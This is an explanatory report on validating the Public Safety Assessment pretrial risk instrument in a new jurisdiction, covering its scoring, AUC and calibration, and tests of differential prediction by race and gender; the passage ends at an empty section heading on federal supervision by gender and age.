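# Validating a Pretrial Risk Instrument in a New Jurisdiction: Predictive Utility and Differential Prediction by Race and Gender

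## Pretrial release decisions and the Public Safety Assessment

A pretrial risk assessment instrument is a points scale that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again if released while a criminal case is open. Courts in many parts of the United States consult one when deciding whom to release and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most common, was developed in 2013 by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, for use anywhere in the country. A court that adopts it therefore usually relies on a scale built largely from the records of defendants elsewhere. To check whether the scale predicts well locally, researchers score past defendants in the new jurisdiction and compare the scores with what happened while those people were out of jail. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues did this with 164,597 Kentucky cases in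 *The Public Safety Assessment* (2018), and also tested whether a given score corresponded to the same risk for Black and white defendants and for men and women.

### What a court decides before trial

The pretrial period runs from arrest until the case ends, and few cases reach trial. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) describes the usual process in that state, where more than 96 percent of cases end before trial. Police take the arrested person to the county jail, where staff book them by recording the arrest and the charge. The sheriff can release some people immediately on a signed promise to appear. The rest can pay the bail listed for their offence in the county's schedule or wait for a judge. Arraignment, the first court hearing, must generally take place within 48 hours, excluding Sundays and holidays. There the judge can set bail, keep the person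 in jail, or release them on their own recognizance, meaning on a promise to return. Standard conditions include staying in the area and away from the victim, and the judge can add check-ins with a pretrial officer or GPS monitoring.

The law presumes pretrial defendants innocent. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the detention of dangerous defendants but wrote that "liberty is the norm". In *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) contrast that principle with California's jails, citing figures that 63 percent of prisoners there had no conviction.

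When deciding whether to hold someone before trial or restrict their release, a court may legally consider only two outcomes: that the person will not return to court, and that they will endanger the public in the meantime (*Pretrial Research Summary*, 2021). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the project that supports courts in using the PSA, published the summary. Judges can still consider a person's job, marriage or ties to the neighbourhood, as DeMichele and colleagues note, since these may bear on whether the person will return.

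Most Californians who post bail pay a commercial bond company a premium, typically 10 percent of the bail, which they generally do not get back even if prosecutors never file charges. People who cannot pay often stay in jail until the case ends, even if they pose little risk. The Judicial Council of California cites work by Megan Stevenson in which detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13 percent, largely because it led people to plead guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

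A scale might help because judges often make these decisions quickly and with limited information. The Vera Institute of Justice tried the first pretrial scale in 1961, in its Manhattan Bail Project, and reported more releases and better court attendance than under a bail schedule tied to the charge. With a scale, staff ask the same questions about every defendant, and the answers relate to court appearance and public safety rather than wealth. Critics doubt that this makes the result fair. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that criminal history reflects heavier policing and punishment of Black Americans, so any scale that counts prior convictions perpetuates that bias.

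### The nine factors and the data behind them

Earlier pretrial instruments combined the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one score. The PSA scores them separately and adds a flag for violence. A failure to appear (FTA) is a missed pretrial hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so a missed hearing does not count if the court does not respond this way. A new criminal arrest (NCA) is any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. A new violent criminal arrest (NVCA) is an arrest during release for a violent offence. The points below come from the official scoring guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

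| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2, and 1 more if 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any prior conviction | 1 | 1 for any prior conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | counted in the line above | 1 | counted in the line above |
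| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The Public Safety Assessment does not use race, ethnicity, gender, housing, schooling or employment. Its developers left these out to reduce the chance of bias against poor people and communities of colour, and kept young age as the only demographic item. They also chose only facts that staff can find without interviewing the defendant. Staff work from the adult criminal record, following the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). DeMichele and colleagues note that, even with race and gender left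 out, groups with the same total may still have different failure rates.

*Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes how the researchers chose the nine risk factors. They gathered nine datasets covering 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before the case ended. They then searched 960 candidate factors for the strongest predictors across places. When any of the chosen factors was present, missed court dates and new arrests rose by 5 percent or more, and new violent arrests nearly doubled. The developers then tested the finished scale on more than 500,000 additional cases.

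APPR usually describes this work as drawing on "approximately 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions", which is correct, but the cases were spread less evenly than that suggests. The datasets covered 189 counties and cities in seven states, plus the 94 federal court districts. The 189 included all 120 Kentucky counties, so the 2018 re-validation tested the PSA on later cases from a state whose data had helped to shape it. About 900,000 of the original 1.5 million cases came from the federal system, where the mix of charges differs from that in county courts.

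### Scoring a defendant by hand

Staff add up the points for missed court dates and for new arrests separately, then convert each total to a score from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk.

| Score | FTA points | NCA points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 |

A hypothetical 30-year-old man arrested for theft has another charge pending (1 point), one earlier misdemeanor conviction (1 point), and one missed court date last year (2 points). His 4 points convert to an FTA score of 4. Without the conviction, he would have 3 points and still score 4. A second missed date last year would bring him to 6 points and a score of 5.

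On the NCA scale, the same record gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed court date, for a total of 5 points and a score of 4. If he were 22 with the same record, he would have 7 points and a score of 5. For violence he has 2 points, one for the pending charge and one for the conviction. The judge sees the PSA's violence result only as a flag, which requires at least 4 points, so he is not flagged.

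The Kentucky paper by DeMichele and colleagues contains a misprint in these conversions. It gives a score of 1 for 1 or 2 NCA points, while the official guide gives a score of 2. Nobody could receive a score of 2 under the misprinted rule, yet the paper's results include 3,575 new arrests among people with that score. The paper also divides the violence points into six steps differently from the guide, but the flag begins at 4 points in both.

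Hand scoring is for illustration only. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit it in real cases to avoid human error. They also forbid combining the three results into one.

A violence flag can easily lead people to overestimate risk, because new violent arrests are uncommon even among people who have the flag. In the national development and validation data, 92 percent of people with the flag had no new violent arrest, compared with 98 percent of people without it, according to training slides from the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), which runs APPR's technical assistance.

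### From scores to release conditions

A score of 4 has no legal effect by itself. Before it starts using the PSA, each jurisdiction has to write a policy that pairs scores with release conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix, and other sources call it a decision-making or release conditions framework. It is typically a grid with the FTA score along one side and the NCA score along the other. For the man in the example, one county's grid might recommend release with text-message reminders and another's might recommend weekly check-ins, and both counties would be using the PSA correctly. The Judicial Council of California (2024), for example, lists a separate framework for each of its pilot sites.

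What a matrix should contain is partly a matter of policy, and guidance differs from some descriptions of practice. In 2018, DeMichele and colleagues described frameworks that ranged from release on recognizance through levels of supervision to a recommendation against release. In 2021, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advised that a matrix should never include detention or money bail, and should offer the least restrictive conditions that will help the person come to court and stay out of trouble.

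The judge then decides, and can depart from the recommendation. Stevenson's study, as summarised by APPR, found that when Kentucky moved to decisions informed by risk scores, the rate of release without money bail initially rose by 13 percent, then fell almost to its previous level. APPR suggests that judges increasingly overrode the results. A re-validation tests only the scores, which can be accurate even if a county's grid is harsh or its judges ignore the recommendations.

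### Other instruments, and the reach of the PSA in 2026

Several other instruments also assess pretrial risk. The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) had nine factors, six on criminal history and three on housing, work and drug use. It was later revised as the VPRAI-R. The Ohio Risk Assessment System's Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT) was designed for Ohio, and Indiana uses its own version, the IRAS-PAT. COMPAS is a commercial product, and its owner, Equivant, does not disclose the instrument's weights.

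In early 2018, a little over 38 state and local jurisdictions used the PSA. By 2026, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* listed four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, from Los Angeles County with 10 million people to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. Three of the counties began using it in 2026. The list gives starting years but no end dates, so a place that has dropped the PSA could still be on it.

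In April 2026 the Judicial Council of California reported that 37 of the state's 58 counties used the PSA or were moving to it, compared with ten each for the Ohio and Virginia instruments and one, San Diego, for a California scale. APPR also lists 37 California counties, 35 of which are on the Council's list. The counties said they chose the PSA because staff can score it from data collected at booking, without an interview, which saves work.

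### Why a new place tests the scale again

Police in one county may arrest people for conduct that would bring only a warning in the next, and courts differ in how readily they issue a warrant over a missed hearing. People with the same record can therefore have different failure rates in different places. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* reports on studies of 2017 and 2018 bookings in two Washington State counties. In Pierce County, 32.5 percent of released people missed court and 29.3 percent had a new arrest. In Thurston County, the figures were 24.5 and 16.5 percent.

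Definitions can also differ between jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's (APPR's) *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), in the edition Arizona uses, requires every jurisdiction to use the developers' definitions of the factors and outcomes, but also to adapt the manual to local circumstances, which includes deciding which offences in the state's criminal code count as violent. APPR therefore advises jurisdictions to validate the PSA before using it, or after one year if they can't do so beforehand, and again every few years.

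The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) requires any pretrial agency that uses a risk assessment tool to validate it at least once every three years, and to publish the scoring, the weights and the validation studies. Under the statute, agencies must use "scientifically accepted methods" to measure the tool's accuracy and reliability in assessing the risk that a person will miss court and the risk to public safety from a new offence. They must also measure "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would not satisfy the law.

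The statute requires agencies to use their own most recent data or, if they have none, lets them use data from "a similar jurisdiction within California", which assumes that one county's results apply to another. The definition doesn't name a statistic or a passing threshold, or say how a disparate effect differs from bias, so whoever carries out the study chooses the test. Sacramento County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022), the county's second, compared groups by how well the scores separated people who failed from people who did not, and by whether people with the same score failed at the same rate across groups.

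## Predictive utility: ranking people and stating their risk

Predictive utility has two parts, ranking and calibration. A score ranks people well if those who go on to fail, by missing court or being arrested, tend to have higher scores than those who do not. It is well calibrated if the failure rate a court expects from a given score matches the rate the court then sees. A scale can rank people well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and the statistic used most in validation studies measures only ranking.

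### How the AUC works

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when failure is rare. Only 1.1 percent of the released defendants in the Kentucky study had a new violent arrest, so predicting no such arrest for anyone would have been right 98.9 percent of the time. Counting correct predictions also requires a cut-off, a score above which the forecast becomes "will fail". A lower cut-off catches more failures but wrongly flags more people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges.

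The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) requires no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scale ranks people no better than chance, and an AUC of 1.0 means everyone who failed scored higher than everyone who did not.

Suppose a court, A, releases 1,000 people and scores them low, medium or high. Of the 500 with low scores, 50 fail, as do 60 of the 300 with medium scores and 70 of the 200 with high scores. That makes 180 failures and 820 successes, or 180 × 820 = 147,600 pairs of one failure and one success. The 70 high-scoring failures outrank all 690 successes with low or medium scores, giving 48,300 pairs. The 60 medium-scoring failures outrank the 450 low-scoring successes, adding 27,000. The other 46,000 pairs with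 tied scores count half. The AUC is (75,300 + 23,000) / 147,600, or about 0.67.

The person who failed had the higher score in 51 percent of the pairs, not in two out of three, as this could easily be read to mean. That person had the lower score in 18 percent, and the other 31 percent were ties.

### The same scale in a second court

Court B uses the same scale and also releases 500 people with low scores, 300 with medium scores and 200 with high scores, but the odds of failure there are twice as high at every score. Odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. A 10 percent failure rate is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, which is 2 failures in every 11 people, or about 18 percent.

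| Score | People released | Failures in court A | Failures in court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 91 (18%) |
| Medium | 300 | 60 (20%) | 100 (33%) |
| High | 200 | 70 (35%) | 104 (52%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 295 (29.5%) |
| AUC | | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The AUC hardly changes because it only compares people within one court, and doubling everyone's odds doesn't change their order. But a judge in B who relied on A's failure rates would expect 180 failures and see about 295. Comparing the two AUCs alone would miss this difference. A medium score in B means nearly the same risk (33 percent) as a high score in A (35 percent). If B copied A's release conditions along with its scale, it would put people with medium scores on lighter conditions than A gives to people who fail about as often.

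A risk estimate can also match the overall failure rate without ranking people. If court A told its judges that every defendant had an 18 percent chance of failing, the estimate would match the overall rate exactly, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it could not distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants.

A PSA score of 4 is not a percentage, and it corresponds to one only when somebody attaches a failure rate from an earlier study. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, describe a common mistake in reading such rates. If 60 percent of the people with a given score failed in the original study, readers may assume that a new person with that score has a 60 percent chance of failing. He belongs to a group in which 60 percent failed, but the score doesn't show whether he is more like those who failed or those who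 didn't. Courts A and B add a second problem, because the group's rate may itself be wrong for the new jurisdiction.

Something similar happens in real courts. In Kentucky, 7.5 percent of released people with the lowest FTA score missed court, compared with 32.1 percent of those with the highest. In *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the corresponding figures are 10 and 51.5 percent. Both studies rate the prediction as at least moderate, yet a New Mexico judge who used Kentucky's rates would badly underestimate how often people with the top score miss court. The match with the invented courts is imperfect, since New Mexico's odds are about 1.4 times Kentucky's at the bottom of the scale and 2.2 times at the top. Some of the gap between the states may come from how their courts record missed dates.

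A calibration test would detect this kind of error. One measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of people at each score. Using A's rates in court B gives an expected calibration error of about 11 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies give such a figure.

### Odds ratios and correlations

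Many reports also give an odds ratio per point, estimated by logistic regression. It is the single number by which the model multiplies the odds of failure for each one-point increase in score. For Kentucky's FTA score it was 1.47. DeMichele and colleagues describe this as a 47 percent increase in the odds for each point, which is not a 47 percent increase in the chance of failing. One more point raises a 10 percent chance to 14 percent and a 20 percent chance to 27 percent. From a score of 1 to a score of 6, the model multiplies the odds by about 6.9. The observed failure rates give a factor of 5.8, so the model somewhat overstates the difference between the ends of the scale.

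Like the AUC, the odds ratio does not measure the overall level of risk. Between a low and a medium score, it is 2.25 in both court A and court B. The level depends on a separate number in the regression table, the constant, which in Kentucky was 0.051 (the odds at a hypothetical score of zero). A court that used the 1.47 without the constant would know how much higher the odds of missing court are at a score of 5 than at a 4, but not how often people with either score miss court.

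The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship between score and outcome. Unlike the AUC, it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the Kentucky results, the three PSA scales rank in opposite orders on the two statistics.

| Outcome in Kentucky | Share of released people | AUC | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 14.8% | 0.646 | 0.188 |
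| New criminal arrest | 10.6% | 0.650 | 0.171 |
| New violent criminal arrest | 1.1% | 0.664 | 0.067 |

Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, measured this effect with the records of 60,415 people in Canadian federal custody. They related 109 yes-or-no items from a risk form to the officer's overall rating of low, moderate or high risk. Some items applied to almost nobody and some to almost everybody. The further an item was from applying to half the people, the smaller its correlation with the rating. The AUC was the least affected of the six statistics they compared, and they recommend it, among others, for comparing studies with different base rates.

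They also point out that the fall in the correlation can be informative. When an outcome is rare, most people predicted to have it will not, and a low correlation reflects that while a high AUC does not. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to violence flags. A flag's likelihood ratio is the share of future violent arrestees who get the flag, divided by the share of everyone else who gets it. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds for a flagged person. If 3 percent of people will have a violent arrest, the starting odds are 3 to 97, and the ratio has to be about 32 or higher for the flag to be right at least half the time.

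At Kentucky's rate of 1.1 percent, the ratio would have to be about 90 for the flag to be right half the time. The PSA's actual ratio there, calculated from the published counts, was a little under 3. Still, 3 percent of people with the flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 1 percent of people without it. Being right half the time is too strict a standard for a flag that leads to a reminder or an extra check-in, and arguably too lenient for one that leads to jail.

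### Whether 0.65 is a good score

DeMichele and colleagues call the Kentucky AUCs "good". They credit their AUC labels to Desmarais and Singh, who reviewed 53 American studies of instruments for predicting whether convicted people would reoffend.

| AUC | Label in criminal justice research |
|---|---|
| 0.54 or below | Poor |
| 0.55 to 0.63 | Fair |
| 0.64 to 0.70 | Good |
| 0.71 or above | Excellent |

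The cut-offs are almost the same as those in an older convention from psychology. Babchishin and Helmus treat AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 as small, moderate and large, because these values come closest to the thresholds that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed for other measures of effect size. An effect that is moderate by this convention is therefore labelled good in criminal justice, and a large one is labelled excellent. DeMichele and colleagues preferred the criminal justice labels because they came from research on criminal justice instruments, so "good" means good compared with other instruments of that kind. The same paper describes the correlations behind these AUCs as small or very weak.

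The labels have since appeared in policy advice. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, from the Washington think tank R Street, presents them as the usual way to read an AUC. By contrast, *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a systematic review, uses no AUC thresholds, on the grounds that researchers choose them after the fact and that they can inflate findings. It also lists reporting calibration alongside ranking among the safeguards against bias.

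Critics of pretrial scales think the labels are too lenient. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had earlier supported the scales, turned against them in 2020. Its *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives the PSA's AUC for missed court dates as 0.644, objects that many disciplines consider anything under 0.7 poor, and concludes that such accuracy cannot justify restricting anyone's liberty.

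In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a reply that began as an open letter to the Institute, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue that a risk scale does not have to be perfect. It only has to improve on judges' unaided estimates, because judges will estimate risk with or without it. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than human ones.

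This is a fair answer to the 0.7 threshold, which is as much a convention as 0.64. But it doesn't justify calling the Kentucky AUC "good", because that AUC compares the PSA with a coin toss, not with Kentucky's judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that even a scale that outperforms judges on its own may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice, for instance because they routinely disregard it. They conclude from studies of real courts that such scales have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

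### The evidence across pretrial instruments

The main summary of how pretrial scales perform is *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021). They searched journals and the "gray" literature of agency and consultancy reports up to December 2018, and found 11 validation studies, described in 13 publications, of six instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The review describes predictive validity as typically good to excellent, which matches the labels above for that range. Sarah Desmarais is the first author of the 2013 report behind those labels, of the review and of the reply to the Institute.

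Differences in predictive validity by gender were small and went in both directions. The studies did not always allow a comparison by race. Where they did, the scales generally predicted about as well for each group, but in three comparisons they did notably worse for defendants of colour than for white defendants, though still in the fair to good range. Where predictive validity means an AUC, it measures how well a scale ranks people within each group. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs but different failure rates at the same score, as courts A and B do.

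The review covers only eleven studies of six instruments, even though it cites a survey in which about two thirds of counties said they used one. Its search ended before the New Mexico study and Sacramento County's second validation. No later review seems to have replaced it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose own review mainly covers research from 2010 to 2025, still take their pretrial range from it.

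Research on people who have already been convicted is more extensive, and its results are less favorable. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* covers 16 independent studies with more than 500 participants each, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. The review rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias. Six of the studies tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a widely used scale for sentencing and probation, and obtained AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. Court B kept court A's ranking because the example changed only the odds, but in these six studies the accuracy of the ranking itself varied, from close to chance in one sample to nearly "excellent" in another.

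## Differential validity and differential prediction

Sacramento County's two comparisons between groups measure different properties, and a scale can do well on one and badly on the other.

Differential validity is a difference between groups in how strongly the score predicts the outcome, usually measured as a gap in AUC. It occurs, for example, if the PSA ranks Black defendants by risk less accurately than it ranks white defendants. Differential prediction, which many studies call predictive bias, is a difference between groups in the failure rate at the same score, such as when Black and white defendants with an FTA score of 4 miss court at different rates. DeMichele and colleagues describe the first as a difference in the strength of the relationship between score and outcome, and the second as a difference in its form. A judge who sets the same conditions for everyone with a 4 is relying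 on that form being the same across groups.

### Unequal AUCs, equal meaning

Suppose that in each of two groups, 10 percent of people with a low score fail, 20 percent with a medium score and 35 percent with a high score. There is then no differential prediction. The groups differ only in how their members are spread over the scores.

| Score | Failure rate in both groups | People in group 1 | Failures in group 1 | People in group 2 | Failures in group 2 |
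|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Medium | 20% | 300 | 60 | 800 | 160 |
| High | 35% | 200 | 70 | 100 | 35 |
| All | | 1,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 205 |
| AUC | | | 0.67 | | 0.57 |

Group 1 has the same numbers as court A, so its AUC is 0.67. Group 2 has 205 failures and 795 successes, which makes 162,975 pairs of one failure and one success. Each of the 35 high-scoring failures outranks 730 successes (25,550 pairs), and each of the 160 medium-scoring failures outranks 90 successes (14,400 pairs). Another 105,575 pairs tie and count half. The AUC is (39,950 + 52,787.5) / 162,975, or about 0.57.

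The AUC is lower in group 2 because eight in ten of its members have the same score, so 65 percent of its pairs tie, compared with 31 percent in group 1. Each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, so the scale doesn't mislead judges about group 2, even though it is "good" for group 1 and only "fair" for group 2 by the labels common in criminal justice research. But the lower AUC matters because the scale identifies only 100 low-risk people in group 2, against 500 in group 1, which makes it less useful for deciding whom in group 2 to release without conditions.

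Conversely, if courts A and B were two groups in one courthouse, an audit that compared only AUCs would miss the doubled odds in B.

Differential prediction can also produce an AUC gap. A third group might have the same score distribution as group 1 (500, 300 and 200) but failure rates of 14, 20 and 27 percent. Its AUC is about 0.59, close to group 2's 0.57, but its scores, unlike group 2's, mean something different than they do in group 1. An audit can't distinguish these two cases from the AUCs alone, so it has to look at the failure rates at each score.

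### The moderated regression test

The usual test fits a logistic regression with three terms:

logit P(fail) = b0 + b1(group) + b2(score) + b3(group × score)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of failing. The group variable is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other group. The reference group's line therefore has intercept b0 and slope b2, and the other group's line has intercept b0 + b1 and slope b2 + b3. So b1 is the difference between the two intercepts, and b3 is the difference between the two slopes. The test is called "moderated" because it is used to check whether group membership changes (moderates) the effect of the score.

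Code low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3. With b0 = −3 and b2 = 0.8, the reference group's failure rates come out at 10, 20 and 35 percent. The other group's rates depend on b1 and b3:

| Score | Reference group | Other group, intercept difference (b1 = 0.7, b3 = 0) | Other group, slope difference (b1 = 0.8, b3 = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Medium (2) | 20% | 33% | 20% |
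| High (3) | 35% | 52% | 27% |

The intercept difference reproduces court B, because adding 0.7 to the logit doubles the odds. The slope difference reproduces the third group. In that column b1 is 0.8, a large gap between the groups, but only at a score of zero, which nobody on this scale can have. At a medium score there is no gap. The same caution applies to the PSA, whose lowest score is 1.

Researchers fit four versions of the equation to the same people:

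| Model | Terms included | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group | The gap in failure between the groups, ignoring the score |
| 2 | Score | One common line for everybody |
| 3 | Group and score | Two lines with the same slope and different intercepts |
| 4 | Group, score and group × score | Two lines free to differ in both |

Researchers then test whether each added term improves the fit by more than chance would. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the outcomes that occurred. Adding a term can never lower the model's maximum likelihood, so the test uses the size of the increase. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the increase in the logarithm of the likelihood. If the added term's true coefficient is zero, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and 10.83 only 0.1 percent of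 the time. Studies with very large samples tend to use the stricter threshold, because with enough people almost any difference passes the looser one.

Comparing models 2 and 3 tests for an intercept difference, and comparing models 3 and 4 tests for a slope difference. Model 1, which neither test uses, shows the gap between the groups before accounting for the score, and therefore how much of that gap the score explains.

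When courts A and B are the two groups, moving from model 2 to model 3 gives a statistic of about 40, far above either threshold. Moving from model 3 to model 4 gives a statistic of almost zero, because the odds in one court are double those in the other at every score. For groups 1 and 2, whose AUCs are 0.67 and 0.57, both steps give almost zero.

Stopping after the intercept comparison is risky because the groups' regression lines may cross near the middle of the scale. One group then fails more often at low scores and less often at high ones, so the two gaps largely cancel and model 3 may fit barely better than model 2. Only the interaction term in model 4 captures the crossing.

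On a graph of the log odds against the score, an intercept difference appears as two parallel lines, and a slope difference as lines that converge, spread apart or cross. Most reports plot predicted failure rates instead, as DeMichele and colleagues do, and on those graphs the gap between groups can change even when the slopes on the log-odds scale are identical. In the intercept column above, for example, the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 13 and then 17. Lines that cross show a slope difference on either kind of graph. In Kentucky, the lines for Black and white defendants crossed at an FTA score of about 4.

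### Cleary's rule and the testing standards

The test for differential prediction comes from college admissions. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), an Educational Testing Service research bulletin, called a test biased against or in favour of a subgroup if it made "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the subgroup's members. To check for this, researchers fit one regression line for everybody and see whether its predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group. Later studies usually cite the journal article, also titled *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1968), for the method.

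Cleary studied how well the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted the grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the two groups' regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which made it slightly biased in their favour.

A test that overpredicts grades helps an applicant, but a scale that overpredicts pretrial failure can keep a defendant in jail. Cleary's definition counts both errors as bias. Cleary remarked that the word "bias" suggests unfairness, particularly when a prediction is too low. In a pretrial audit, that concern applies particularly when a prediction is too high.

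The rule later became professional guidance. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, describes two approaches: comparing slopes and intercepts between two groups, and looking for systematic deviations from a common line. The *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a separate guide for hiring tests, states more bluntly that any slope or intercept difference between subgroups is predictive bias. DeMichele and colleagues credit that statement to the *Standards*, but *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2023) makes clear that it comes from the *Principles*.

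Aguinis and Culpepper also describe a long debate over whether the method works. Most of the older studies of college tests found no slope differences and small intercept differences, with grades predicted too high for Black students. In 2010 Aguinis and others simulated almost 16 billion samples and concluded that the method was itself biased. It tended to miss real slope differences and to report intercept differences favouring minority groups where there were none. But in 2022 Dahlke and Sackett, using a new measure of effect size, again concluded that the bias in such tests was small and was mostly overprediction for minority test takers. The simulations concern ordinary regression on grades and job ratings, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for logistic regression on arrests. They are still a reason to doubt that failing to find an interaction proves the slopes equal.

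### Federal supervision: race

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp brought the method into criminal justice research. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), they tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction and which services to offer them. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes, and add up to at most 18 points. The study's outcomes were any new arrest and any new arrest for violence, over at least a year.

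The study randomly paired each Black person among 48,475 eligible people with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, which gave a matched sample of 33,074 (the abstract gives 34,794). In this sample, 31 percent of Black people and 24 percent of white people had a new arrest. The significance threshold was p < 0.001, so a likelihood-ratio statistic had to exceed 10.83.

| Matched sample | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
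|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black people | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| AUC, white people | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| AUC gap significant | Yes | No |
| Intercept comparison | 9.1 | 16.93 |
| Slope comparison | 10.64 | 0.28 |

The tests for differential validity and differential prediction gave different results. The AUC gap was significant for any arrest, with no significant difference in intercept or slope. For violent arrest, the intercept differed significantly but the AUC gap was not significant. The AUC gap was 0.03 for both outcomes, but violent arrests were much rarer (7 percent against 27), so the gap was harder to distinguish from chance.

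At the same score, white people's odds of a violent arrest were modestly lower than Black people's, by about 17 percent, so a single regression line for both groups overestimated white people's risk. Among people the PCRA classed as moderate risk, 16 percent of Black people and 14 percent of white people had a violent arrest. In the high-risk class, the figures were 23 and 19 percent. The score accounted for most of the gap in arrests of any kind, where white people's odds were 28 percent lower before controlling for the score and 8 percent lower after.

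Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that there was little evidence of bias and that a given score had essentially the same meaning for both groups. The effect sizes support this conclusion better than the significance tests do. The slope comparison for any arrest (10.64) fell just short of the significance threshold they used, but would easily have been significant at a conventional one. When they reran the analysis to allow for different lengths of follow-up, the interaction was significant, though small.

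Matching matters more, because an officer reads scores for everyone on his caseload, not just for people matched on age, sex and offence. In the full group of 48,475, white people's odds at the same score were about 26 percent lower for violent arrest and 19 percent lower for any arrest, and both intercept differences were significant. The slope difference for any arrest was also significant, though again tiny. Skeem and Lowenkamp call this a similar pattern, which is true for violent arrest but not for any arrest. The matched sample is useful for comparing Black and white people with age, sex and offence held equal, but Cleary's rule concerns whether one line fits both groups as they are, so testing it requires the full group. In that group, the PCRA understated Black people's arrest rates relative to white people's, the opposite of the error critics of risk scales usually fear.

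They also tested each part of the scale separately. The substance abuse and social networks parts predicted any arrest better for white people than for Black people. They suspect items such as "unmarried", which may be a weaker sign of a Black person's social ties because being unmarried is more common among Black Americans. The total score showed much less of this difference, so a total can pass a test for differential prediction even when some of its items would fail.

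### Federal supervision: gender and age

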